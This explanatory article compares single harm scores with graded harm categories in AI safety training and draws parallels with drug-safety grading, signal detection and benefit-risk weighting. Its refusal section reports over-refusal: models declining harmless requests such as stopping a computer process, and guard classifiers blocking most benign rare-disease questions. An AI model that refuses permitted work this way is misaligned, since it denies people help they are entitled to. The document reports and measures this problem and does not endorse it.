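# One harm score or many graded harm categories in AI safety training

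## What is the choice between one harm score and many graded categories?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude learn to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Their developers then train them further, partly to make them useful and partly to stop them from producing harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. This later training needs a signal that separates worse responses from better ones. Developers can use a single harm score that covers all the harm in a response, or they can judge each kind of harm separately and grade how bad it is. Drug safety researchers have long given separate grades to adverse events, the unfavourable medical occurrences that follow a treatment. AI developers use both approaches, often within one project, with many categories at one stage and a single number at another.

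### Training after pretraining

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with "George W. Bush" and then produces scraps of web pages, including text about governors and executive orders.

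Developers usually begin to correct this with instruction fine-tuning. They collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers word by word. Next they collect comparisons: the model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, typically a language model altered so that its output is one number. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

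P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the choices raters made are as probable as possible under this formula. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Comparisons alone can therefore rank responses by harm but cannot set the point at which a response becomes acceptable.

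In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. Many developers now replace or supplement the fitted reward model with an AI judge, a language model that reads the response, often along with a written policy, and returns a verdict. With either kind of scorer, the usual algorithms take one number per response. If harm is described with several grades, developers therefore need a combining rule, a formula that turns those grades into one number or one decision.

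### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a response that declines the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, says that older safety training taught the model to sort prompts into safe ones to answer fully and unsafe ones to decline. Some developers now recognise a third option. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model whose parameters anyone can download, separates refusing from pivoting, where the response does not fulfil the request but gives substantive help with something else, such as safety resources.

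Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, and it tends to happen when the request looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program. Early chat models did refuse such questions. Lambert reproduces a reply in which the assistant declines to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being", though he blames developers' data guidelines and deployment settings as much as the training method.

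Training a model to give fewer harmful answers tends to make it refuse more harmless requests (over-refusal). During reinforcement learning, the safety-trained version of Beam's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. After Reflection AI merged that version with one trained for other skills, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

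Older test questions have become easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these models wrote refusals to at most 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, a standard set, but to between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Refusals can also come from a guard model, a separate classifier that providers often run to stop requests before the chat model answers. On one hard set of benign prompts, the classifier in front of Claude Opus 5 blocked 17.4% and the model itself declined a further 6.2%. In an extreme case, reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), blocks stopped nearly every question in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, while three comparison models refused none. Such figures are poor evidence about the effects of a training signal unless researchers first separate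 the filter's decisions from the model's.

### Category, grade and weight

Discussions of harm labels often confuse harm categories, severity grades and weights. A harm category is a kind of harm, such as privacy violation or physical injury, that raters label separately from other kinds. A severity grade is a step on an ordered scale of how bad a harm is within its category. A weight is the importance of one category relative to another in a rule that combines them.

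*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a safety dataset from Peking University, labels harm by 19 categories and three grades: minor, moderate and severe. Under privacy violation, accidentally revealing a friend's contact details is minor, and leaking millions of sensitive records is severe. The labels don't specify how many minor privacy violations equal one moderate fraud, so anyone who adds up the grades has to decide how much weight each category gets. Using a plain sum is also a choice of weights, because it gives every category a weight of one.

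In practice, grades can already include some of the comparison between categories that weights are meant to make. Ji and colleagues define their three levels once for all categories, by how far the damage spreads and who has to respond to it, so their examples include no severe copyright infringement and no minor human trafficking. If the scale instead ran from the mildest to the worst case within each category, a top grade for copyright infringement would mean less harm than a top grade for human trafficking, and the weights would have to account for the difference.

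A scale may also measure something other than severity. The reward rubric in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) runs from 1, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 5, for complete and usable fulfilment of a harmful request. A requested slur and working malware can both earn a 5, because the score measures how fully the response delivered what the user asked for, not the category of harm or how much damage would follow. Reflection AI's four labels for requests, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, indicate how obvious the harm is, so a blatant request for pirated text can get the same label as a blatant request for a nerve agent.

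### Where categories can appear

A safety project can use harm categories in its choice of prompts, its labels, its training signal or its evaluation. A project that uses them in one of these places doesn't necessarily use them in the others.

Developers most often use harm categories to put together prompts. A developer who wants a model to behave well on fraud, self-harm and cybercrime needs prompts about each. Ji and colleagues generated prompts for each category independently and asked for three levels of harm within each. Reflection AI drew its reinforcement-learning tasks from every harm category in its policy, with one harmless task for every five harmful ones. The choice of prompts determines what the model practises on, whatever form the score takes.

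Labels record the category and perhaps the grade of a particular prompt or response. Producing them takes money and rater time, and developers can use them for many purposes, such as filtering data, training a guard model, and checking coverage. Labels affect the chat model only if someone builds them into its training.

The training signal usually omits most of the detail about harm categories. Reflection AI's judge classes each response as answered, pivoted or refused. A response to a harmful request passes if the model refused or pivoted, and a response to a harmless request passes if the model answered, regardless of category. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that checks each response on ten facets, including self-harm, hate speech and medical safety, but then reduces the result to one of three rewards: −1.0 for unsafe, +1.25 for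 safe, and +2.50 for safe and friendly. A response that fails for dangerous medical advice gets the same −1.0 as one that fails for hate speech.

Other designs use categories to choose the standard for scoring a response, but the chat model receives only the resulting number. Yuan and colleagues assign each safety prompt a category with its own written policy. The judge scores compliance with that policy from 0 to 1, with lower scores for worse violations, and training multiplies this score by a helpfulness score. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model a list of categories as part of its input, each with a guideline that a developer can tighten, relax or delete. This model also outputs a single value between 0 and 1.

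A dataset may therefore have many categories while the model is trained with a single score. PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories and three grades, but the cost model that Ji and colleagues fit to it, a reward model for harm, learns from comparisons and a harmful-or-harmless label. A model trained with such a score could still learn to treat fraud and self-harm differently, because it is given the prompt and receives different rewards on different prompts. But the score doesn't show which kind of harm lowered it.

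Categories often return in evaluation. Reflection AI tests Beam on 15 categories, with 100 conversations in each, and averages the results. Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. About half of the conversations were adversarial, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. An average can also hide poor performance in a single category. A model that handled 95% of harmful requests correctly in fourteen categories and 3.5% in the fifteenth would also score 88.9%. Reflection AI reports results by category as well, which is useful because *HarmProfile* (2026) found that leading models differ in the categories where their risks concentrate, as well as in their overall harmfulness.

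### Three responses with the same total

Adding category grades into one harm score loses detail. Suppose raters grade responses from 0 (no harm) to 4 (the worst) on physical injury, privacy violation, fraud and insult, in that order. Response A contains working instructions for a weapon but is otherwise unobjectionable, so its grades are (4, 0, 0, 0). Response B contains a trace of every harm, so its grades are (1, 1, 1, 1). Response C reveals where a private person lives and hints at how to cheat them, so its grades are (0, 3, 1, 0). Each set of grades adds up to 4, though few people would call the three responses equally harmful.

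| Combining rule | A (4, 0, 0, 0) | B (1, 1, 1, 1) | C (0, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Worst grade | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Unsafe if any grade is 1 or more | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Unsafe if any grade is 2 or more | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Sum, physical injury counted twice | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum, privacy violation counted twice | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The sum shows the total amount of harm but not how it is distributed across categories. Thirty-five sets of grades add up to 4, and training on the sum doesn't favor any of them over the others. Adding the grades also assumes that a grade of 4 is exactly four times as bad as a grade of 1, whereas an ordered scale shows only that 4 is worse than 3.

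Scoring each response by its worst grade ranks A above C and C above B, as most readers probably would. But this score ignores all the other grades. A response graded (4, 4, 4, 4) scores the same as A, so a model that has already reached grade 4 in one category gets no extra penalty for reaching it in the other three. Like the sum, the worst grade also doesn't show which category the harm is in.

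A safe/unsafe label discards the most information. With the line drawn at grade 1, all three responses are unsafe, as are 624 of the 625 possible sets of grades. Moving the line to grade 2 makes B safe, but A and C still get the same label. The label is often enough for a guard model, which must either block a response or let it through. It is less useful for training, because a response that improves from grade 4 to grade 2 is still labeled unsafe and gets no credit.

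Weights restore some of the difference between categories, but the ranking then depends on who sets the weights. Counting physical injury twice makes A the worst of the three. Counting privacy violation twice instead makes A the mildest and C the worst, even though no rater's grades have changed.

### The case for each side

One argument for a single score is that training will need one number in the end. A rater who compares two whole responses can weigh different kinds of harm against each other directly, so nobody has to set explicit weights that would be hard to defend. A single score also avoids having to separate overlapping kinds of harm. This was difficult for Ji and colleagues, who found that finer categories were harder to keep distinct and that their annotators labelled some items inconsistently.

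The argument for graded categories is that a single score can't be separated back into the kinds of harm behind it. With separate grades, a developer can set a stricter limit for weapons than for rudeness, see which kind of harm has got worse in a new version, and change the rule for one category without collecting every judgement again. Grades also give training intermediate values between pass and fail. Jiang and colleagues consider these essential because, in their account, all-or-nothing safety judgements are too coarse a reward for reinforcement learning and often produce overcautious models that refuse harmless requests.

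## How do drug safety systems classify, grade and weigh harm?

When harm follows a treatment, drug safety staff name the event, grade its intensity, record its consequences and estimate how likely it is that the drug caused it. Each judgement has its own vocabulary or scale, and the results normally stay in separate fields until a regulator weighs all the drug's harms against its benefits.

In an invented case that illustrates the sequence, a 68-year-old woman takes a painkiller from the same family as ibuprofen for her arthritis. After three weeks she passes black stools, feels faint and goes to hospital, where doctors look into her stomach with a camera and find its wall bleeding. Her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has fallen to 7.6 grams per decilitre. She stops the painkiller and receives a blood transfusion. The bleeding ends, and she goes home four days later.

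### Naming the event

One doctor might report this as a "stomach bleed" and another as "black tarry stools". Safety staff translate such phrases into MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that they can count reports from different countries and companies together. The dictionary has five levels. Ness (2025), in *CTCAE v.6*, a course for cancer-trial staff, gives the number of terms at each level in version 28.0:

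| MedDRA level | Number of terms | Where the stomach bleed goes |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High level group term | 337 | Gastrointestinal haemorrhages NEC (not elsewhere classified) |
| High level term | 1,739 | Gastric and oesophageal haemorrhages |
| Preferred term | 26,920 | Gastric haemorrhage |
| Lowest level term | 89,774 | Gastric hemorrhage |

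The lowest level holds synonyms and variant spellings, so the coder can stay close to the reporter's words. Each preferred term stands for a single medical concept, and analysts usually count reports at that level.

The coder must still choose which terms to record. The woman's black stools and anaemia each have their own term, melaena for the stools and anaemia for the other. If every report of a stomach bleed contributed all three terms, one illness would look like three harms. The US National Cancer Institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025), the standard list of graded events for cancer trials, deals with some of this overlap in notes beside the terms. According to the note for melaena, staff should record the final diagnosis or cause once they know it, here gastric haemorrhage. According to the note for aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow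 to make blood cells, they should not report the low cell counts separately. No such note covers anaemia after a stomach bleed, so a trial could properly record both.

### Grading its severity

MedDRA supplies a name but no severity. In a cancer trial, staff take the severity grade from CTCAE, which has a general definition of each grade and a specific description for each event:

| Grade | General definition, abridged | Gastric haemorrhage |
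|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mild; no or mild symptoms; no treatment needed | Mild symptoms; no treatment needed |
| 2 | Moderate; minimal, local or noninvasive treatment needed; limits activities such as shopping or cooking | Moderate symptoms; treatment needed |
| 3 | Severe or medically significant but not immediately life-threatening; hospital care needed; disabling; limits self-care such as washing or eating | Hospitalisation |
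| 4 | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed | Life-threatening; urgent treatment needed |
| 5 | Death related to the event | Death |

A semicolon means "or", so one matching condition is enough for a grade. If the woman's life was never in immediate danger, her bleed is grade 3. Her anaemia is also grade 3, because her haemoglobin fell below 8.0 and she needed a transfusion.

The first version of these criteria, from 1982, had 49 terms. Version 5, from 2017, has 837 terms in 26 organ classes (Le-Rademacher, Hillman and colleagues, *Adverse Event Burden Score*, 2020). The National Cancer Institute published the current version, 6.0, in July 2025. Version 5 will remain in use for years because the institute's trials that began with it will use it until they end (National Cancer Institute, *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs*, 2025).

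CTCAE combines the two ways of building a severity scale described in the previous section. The general definitions are the same for every event, as in the dataset of Ji and colleagues, but doctors have also written out what each grade means for each event. They left some grades empty, so flatulence stops at grade 2 and cardiac arrest starts at grade 4. A raised level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase can now only be grade 1 because, as Ness explains, the rise alone is a poor sign of liver damage. The empty grades build in a rough comparison between categories, since flatulence can never be graded as high as cardiac arrest.

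Harms of different kinds that share a grade are only roughly comparable. A patient with 40,000 platelets per cubic millimetre of blood has grade 3 thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the cells that help blood to clot, and may feel well. A patient whose mouth pain is so bad that they can't feed themselves also has a grade 3 event. Both matter to a doctor, but few patients would call them equally bad.

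Grades also depend on the version of the grading criteria. Gauthier points out in *Important Shift in Cytopenia Grading* that version 6 lowers the grade of many blood counts. A platelet count of 20,000 was grade 4 in version 5 but is grade 3 in version 6. A drug could therefore appear to cause fewer life-threatening events in a new trial than in an old one even if patients' blood counts were just as low. The National Cancer Institute has published a table that matches every version 5 term and grade to its version 6 counterpart.

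### Severe and serious

In drug regulation, "severe" and "serious" mean different things. The FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), the US edition of the international guideline ICH E2A, uses "severe" only for the intensity of an event. An event is serious if it results in death, immediate danger of death, a new or longer hospital stay, persistent or significant disability, or a birth defect. Doctors can also use their judgement to classify an important event as serious if it jeopardises the patient or needs treatment to prevent one of those outcomes. The guideline's examples include convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

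A severe headache usually isn't serious in this sense. A brief faint can be mild but still count as serious if doctors admit the patient to hospital because of it. An event meets the danger-of-death criterion only if the patient was at risk of dying when it happened, not if it might have killed them had it been worse.

Seriousness and grade often agree, partly because the definitions of seriousness and grade 3 both include hospital care, but one can't replace the other. In *Mining severe drug-drug interaction adverse events using Semantic Web technologies*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2015) converted the codes for serious outcomes in the FDA's database of reports into CTCAE grades. They treated death as grade 5, a life-threatening outcome as grade 4 and every other serious outcome as grade 3. Of the 601 combinations of two drugs and an event that they found, 484 were grade 3. This conversion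 gives a birth defect, a permanent disability and a short hospital stay the same grade, and it never gives a serious event grade 1 or 2.

Regulators use seriousness mainly to decide which reactions must be reported quickly. In a clinical trial, a company must report a suspected drug reaction within 7 calendar days if it is unexpected and fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. For drugs already on sale, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), in effect since March 2026, also sets a 15-day limit for expedited reports. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an event or other relevant observation, such as an overdose.

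Severity still matters, because it helps determine whether a reaction is unexpected. Painkillers of this family carry a warning about stomach bleeding, so the woman's bleed is expected, and in a trial it would not normally qualify for a rapid report. If she had died, the European Medicines Agency would treat the reaction as unexpected unless the drug's label mentioned that it could be fatal. Similarly, a first report of sudden liver failure is unexpected for a drug whose documents mention only hepatitis.

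Safety staff do combine harms when they sort reports. If any event in a report is serious, they classify the whole report as serious. This is the worst-grade rule from the previous section with only two grades. It suits sorting because the aim is to get the report read soon, and the reader can still see the details of each event.

### Judging whether the drug caused it

An adverse event may have any cause. It counts as an adverse drug reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. For drugs on sale, regulators treat any event that a doctor or patient reports unprompted as a suspected reaction, even if the reporter gives no opinion about the cause. Assessors then judge how strong the suspicion is.

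Many drug safety systems judge whether a drug caused a reported event using a system from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), the Swedish body that runs the WHO's international database of reports. An assessor places each case in one of six categories. "Certain" requires plausible timing, no other explanation and a convincing response when the patient stops the drug. "Probable" requires other explanations to be unlikely. A case is "possible" if the timing fits but another disease or drug could also explain the event, and "unlikely" if the timing makes a link improbable. The other two categories are for cases that await more data and cases that nobody can assess.

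The Naranjo questionnaire, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, replaces this overall impression with ten questions and fixed points. "Don't know" always scores 0. The table applies the scoring in LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, to the invented patient:

| Question | Yes | No | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
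| Did the event start after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Not investigated, 0 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Did the blood contain a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Not measured, 0 |
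| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Dose unchanged, 0 |
| Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No, 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |

The total is 5. Scores of 9 or more mean a definite reaction, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful, so this one is probable. If doctors had found a stomach infection that could have caused the bleed by itself, the total would be 4 and the reaction only possible. If they had looked for other causes and ruled them out, the total would be 7.

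The questionnaire is a weighted combining rule and has the weaknesses of such rules. LiverTox notes that its scoring doesn't reflect what matters most for liver injury, such as the exact time to onset and a list of diagnoses to exclude. In a comparison on 225 suspected cases of liver injury, two reviewers using the questionnaire agreed on only 45% of cases. They agreed on 72% when using RUCAM, a scale made for the liver. The questionnaire, a general rule, worked reasonably well in its authors' own test but did badly on liver injury, which called for different evidence.

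Missing information also lowers the total. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026), experts applied the questionnaire to 723 reports from the FDA's database. They gave 99% of the reports 0 for timing because the treatment dates were missing, and gave every report 0 on the questions about toxic blood levels, dose and earlier reactions. The average total was 2.51, in the "possible" range. A low score can therefore mean either that the drug probably didn't cause the event or that the report left out the dates.

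None of these judgements depends on the event's severity. An elderly patient's fatal heart attack may have nothing to do with a new painkiller, while a mild rash that returns with every dose almost certainly comes from the drug. If safety staff multiplied severity by the probability of causation, a death with a doubtful link and a rash with a certain one could get the same score. New evidence about the cause would also change the recorded severity, even though the event itself was the same. Even a grade 5 event in CTCAE need not be caused by the drug, because the grade is defined as death related to the adverse event, which may have another cause.

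### Finding signals across many reports

A single report rarely settles a question about a widely used drug. The FDA's database received 781,619 reports in 2011 and more than two million in 2025, according to Heckmann and colleagues. Analysts search such databases for signals, which are hints that deserve investigation. A signal may point to a new link between a drug and an event or to a new aspect of a known link.

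Drug safety analysts examine each pair of a drug and an event separately. A single report can contain many pairs. For example, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) obtained 1,562 pairs from 215 reports. For each pair, analysts check whether the event makes up a larger share of the reports for that drug than of the reports for other drugs.

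Suppose a database has 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a new painkiller. The numbers in this example are invented. "Stomach or bowel bleeding" covers four preferred terms: gastric haemorrhage, haematemesis (vomiting blood), melaena and gastrointestinal haemorrhage.

| | Stomach or bowel bleeding | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 12 | 988 |
| All other drugs | 400 | 98,600 |

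The odds that a report for the new painkiller concerns bleeding are 12 to 988, and for other drugs they are 400 to 98,600. The reporting odds ratio divides the first by the second:

(12 / 988) / (400 / 98,600) = (12 × 98,600) / (988 × 400) ≈ 3.0.

With only 12 reports, chance could account for part of the difference, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ratio, about 1.10, and its standard error, √(1/12 + 1/988 + 1/400 + 1/98,600) ≈ 0.295. They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to ratios, which gives an interval from 1.7 to 5.3. This pair meets a common rule for a signal, which requires the lower end to be above 1 and at least three reports.

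The result is a signal, which is a reason to investigate. It does not show that the painkiller triples the risk of bleeding, because the reports do not show how many people took the drug or how many bleeds went unreported, and news coverage can bring in a rush of reports about one drug. Staff at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre and outside clinicians then read the individual cases and search the medical literature, according to the centre's page *Clinical assessment*. They judge a series of cases by the criteria for causation that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, which include the timing of the event, its relation to dose and its biological plausibility.

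### Terms that are too fine or too coarse

The signal in this example depends on how analysts group the events. Suppose that the 12 bleeds split evenly among the four preferred terms, and so do the 400 bleeds for other drugs. Suppose also that stomach and bowel problems of every kind account for 152 of the painkiller's reports and 15,000 of the others. The same reports then give three different results:

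| How analysts group the reports | Reports for the painkiller | Reporting odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each preferred term separately | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 9.4 |
| Four bleeding terms together | 12 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| All gastrointestinal disorders | 152 | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Counting the bleeds under four separate terms dilutes the signal. Each term still has a ratio of 3.0, but three reports are too few to rule out chance, so none of the terms passes. Counting the whole organ class together masks the signal, because the excess of bleeds is lost among common complaints such as nausea and the ratio falls to 1.0. The larger number of reports also narrows the interval around that ratio, which makes the result look more reassuring than it should.

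Dilution is a practical problem because MedDRA has so many terms. In a deliberately varied sample of 55,177 reports from the FDA's database, Heckmann and colleagues found 4,668 drugs and 9,168 preferred terms, which make about 43 million possible pairs. Most of those pairs can have only a few reports or none. Grouping terms at a higher level of the hierarchy doesn't always solve the problem, because related terms can belong to different organ classes. For example, MedDRA classes anaemia as a blood disorder but puts a low haemoglobin reading with test results.

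MedDRA's maintainers publish Standardised MedDRA Queries, which are sets of terms related to one medical condition, such as gastrointestinal haemorrhage, wherever those terms appear in the hierarchy. Many have a narrow version, with terms that very probably describe the condition, and a broad version that catches more cases but also more irrelevant ones. Analysts can run the signal calculation on both single terms and these sets, and they can regroup the reports later because the original codes stay in the database. Running every grouping produces more false alarms, so analysts do better to choose groupings on medical grounds before they see which ones give a signal.

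CTCAE makes similar choices about which terms to keep. Ness lists anal, colonic, rectal and lower gastrointestinal haemorrhage among the terms that version 6 drops, and vomiting blood, fresh blood from the bowel and melaena among those it adds. Staff can often see which of the new terms applies before they know where the bleeding is. Version 6 also drops separate terms for fractures of the ankle, hip, spine and wrist. A trial that records only "fracture" will have more events under that term, but readers can't tell from that term alone whether a drug causes hip fractures in particular.

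### Events that get attention whatever their count

Statistics work poorly for very rare events, and some events are too dangerous for reviewers to wait for a pattern. The European Medicines Agency keeps a short list of designated medical events, which are serious, rare and often caused by drugs. The list includes aplastic anaemia and toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. Reviewers look at reports of these events even if the reporting odds ratio shows nothing unusual. WHO-ART, an earlier vocabulary for drug reactions, similarly marked some terms as "critical" because they might indicate serious disease, according to Qinecsa's *PV Glossary*.

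A much longer European list of important medical events helps staff decide whether an event is serious when the report is unclear. Both lists give some categories special treatment without assigning weights. Nobody has to work out how many headaches equal one case of aplastic anaemia, because no number of headaches can hide that case. The drawback is that someone must decide which events belong on the list. A harm that nobody thought to include will be noticed only if it shows up in the statistics or an individual reader spots it.

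### Weighing harms against benefits

A regulator eventually has to decide whether to approve the painkiller, add a warning, restrict its use or take it off the market. To decide, it has to weigh the separate harms against one another and against the pain relief.

The FDA uses a structured framework to weigh a drug's benefits and risks in words. Its reviewers fill in a table with rows for the condition, the current treatment options, the benefit, and the risk and its management. For each row they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They end with a statement explaining how they weighed everything. For a painkiller, they might write that the evidence of pain relief is strong, that bleeding occurs mostly in older patients, and that a second drug to protect the stomach would lower the risk. Companies can submit numerical analyses as supporting evidence,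 but the framework has no standard weights and doesn't produce a score.

The European Medicines Agency also relies mainly on judgement, helped by an effects table that lists the main benefits and harms with their size and uncertainty. But in a project on benefit-risk methods, it examined approaches with explicit numerical weights. In one of these, multi-criteria decision analysis, assessors score each effect from 0 (the worst level under consideration) to 100 (the best), multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

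Suppose assessors compare two painkillers. Drug A gives good pain relief to 60% of patients and drug B to 50%. Over a year, A causes stomach bleeds in 2% of patients and heart attacks in 0.2%, while B causes bleeds in 0.5% and heart attacks in 0.8%. These figures are invented. The assessors set the scales from 20% to 60% for pain relief, from 2% to 0% for bleeds and from 1% to 0% for heart attacks.

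| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief, 0 to 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Avoiding bleeds, 0 to 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Avoiding heart attacks, 0 to 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 74 | 58.5 |
| Total with weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 | 46 | 64 |

Drug A does better with the first set of weights and drug B with the second. To choose weights, assessors should ask how much it matters to go from the worst to the best level on each scale, not just whether a bleed is worse than a heart attack. In this example, they would ask whether cutting bleeds from 2% to zero matters more than cutting heart attacks from 1% to zero. The weight for bleeding therefore depends on the range its scale covers. If the scale ran from 4% to zero instead, the improvement would be twice as large, and its weight relative to the others would have to double.

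Supporters of explicit weights argue that regulators already weigh harms, and that writing the weights down lets others criticize them. Two experts who disagree about drug A can find out whether they disagree about the rate of bleeding or about how much bleeding matters. They can also change one weight at a time and see when the decision changes. Patients can supply weights too, and someone in constant pain may accept a risk of bleeding that a healthy assessor would not. A committee that describes risks only in words can more easily be inconsistent, calling a risk "acceptable" for one drug and "unacceptable" for another without anyone noticing that the risks were the same size.

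Critics reply that the total looks more precise than its inputs. The formula treats a heart attack rate from a large trial and a guess about a rare liver injury as the same kind of number, and it may leave out a harm that nobody has measured. Reasonable people also choose different weights. Le-Rademacher and colleagues, who propose a weighted sum of graded events for cancer trials, call their weights subjective and suggest agreeing on them in advance with doctors and other interested parties. Adding also lets a large gain in comfort make up for a small increase in deaths, which some people would reject however large the gain.

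The second and third criticisms also apply to judgements made in words, because a committee that approves drug A has accepted some trade-off between bleeding and pain relief. False precision is more specific to numbers, and assessors can reduce it by reporting a range of totals. Numbers are most useful when the choice is close and the main effects are well measured. The weights make no difference when one drug is better on every important effect. If the main danger is a rare harm that nobody has measured, a weighted total can hide the most important uncertainty.

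## What is lost when drug trials reduce many harms to one number?

Cancer trials record harm in far more detail than they publish. A patient may have a dozen adverse events, each graded by severity, in one treatment cycle (the few weeks between one round of a drug and the next), and a large trial follows hundreds of patients through many cycles. To compare how hard two treatments are on patients, statisticians usually reduce each patient's record to a single number. How they calculate that number determines which harms they can detect.

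### Worst grades and counts of severe events

Razaee, Amini and colleagues (2020) report in *On the properties of the toxicity index and its statistical efficiency* that large trials most often summarise each patient by the worst grade, the highest CTCAE grade of any event the patient had. This leaves out all the other grades and how long each event lasted. Le-Rademacher and colleagues describe three real patients whose worst grade was 2. One had 8 events in five treatment cycles. Another had 47 in three cycles, and in a single cycle had breathlessness, vomiting, nausea, fatigue, abdominal pain and 13 other problems.

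Trials also report how many patients had an event of grade 3 or higher. This count works well for a drug whose typical harms are severe. In a trial of sorafenib for desmoid tumours, which grow slowly and are not malignant, 47% of patients on the drug had a grade 3 or 4 event, compared with 25% on placebo.

The same count would have left out most of the harm in a lung cancer trial of carboxyaminotriazole, a drug that turned out not to work. Nausea affected 62% of patients on the drug and 30% on placebo, and fatigue affected 55% and 29%, but most of these events were grade 1 or 2. These milder events seem to have mattered to patients. Among those on the drug, patients who left the trial because of side effects or by choice had grades that added up to an average of 8 to 9 per cycle, compared with 2 to 5 for those who left mainly because their cancer had grown.

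An average of the grades uses every event, but it can fall as a patient gets worse. Razaee and colleagues compare a patient who has six grade 1 events and two grade 2 events with one who has two grade 1 events and one grade 2 event. The first patient has more events of both grades but a lower average, 1.25 compared with 1.33, because the extra mild events pull it down.

### The yes/no rule that sets a cancer drug's dose

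Researchers summarize harms most drastically in the first human trials of a new cancer drug, which they run to find a dose. For each patient, they traditionally record only whether a dose-limiting toxicity occurred, which often means an event of grade 3 or higher in the first treatment cycle. In the standard design, three patients take a low dose. If none of them has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more take the next dose up. If one does, three more take the same dose. Once two patients on one dose have had a dose-limiting toxicity, the researchers stop, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose, which later trials use.

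This rule suited chemotherapy. As *US FDA's Dose Optimization Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments of Oncology Approvals* explains, higher doses of chemotherapy drugs often do more damage to the tumour, so doctors wanted to give as much as patients could bear, especially when few other treatments existed. Severe toxicity was the main reason to stop raising the dose, and a yes/no record of it was enough to find the dose at which to stop.

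Many newer cancer drugs block one molecule that the cancer needs. Once a dose blocks nearly all of it, a higher dose may add side effects without adding benefit. Patients may take these drugs for years. Suppose six patients on a new pill all get moderate diarrhoea (grade 2) that never goes away. The researchers record no dose-limiting toxicities, just as they would if nobody had side effects, and raise the dose. Such diarrhoea is a nuisance for three weeks, but over two years it can make people stop taking a drug that works. FDA officials warn of this problem in The ASCO Post's *How to Get the Dose Right*.

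The FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses. According to the agency's page on the initiative, *Project Optimus*, companies too often start the trials that approval will depend on before they know enough about the dose. The FDA followed this with guidance in August 2024. According to *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026), its main recommendations are that companies consider comparing several doses, preferably by assigning patients to them at random, and that they look at lasting low-grade harms, harms that appear late, dose interruptions and reductions, and patients' own reports.

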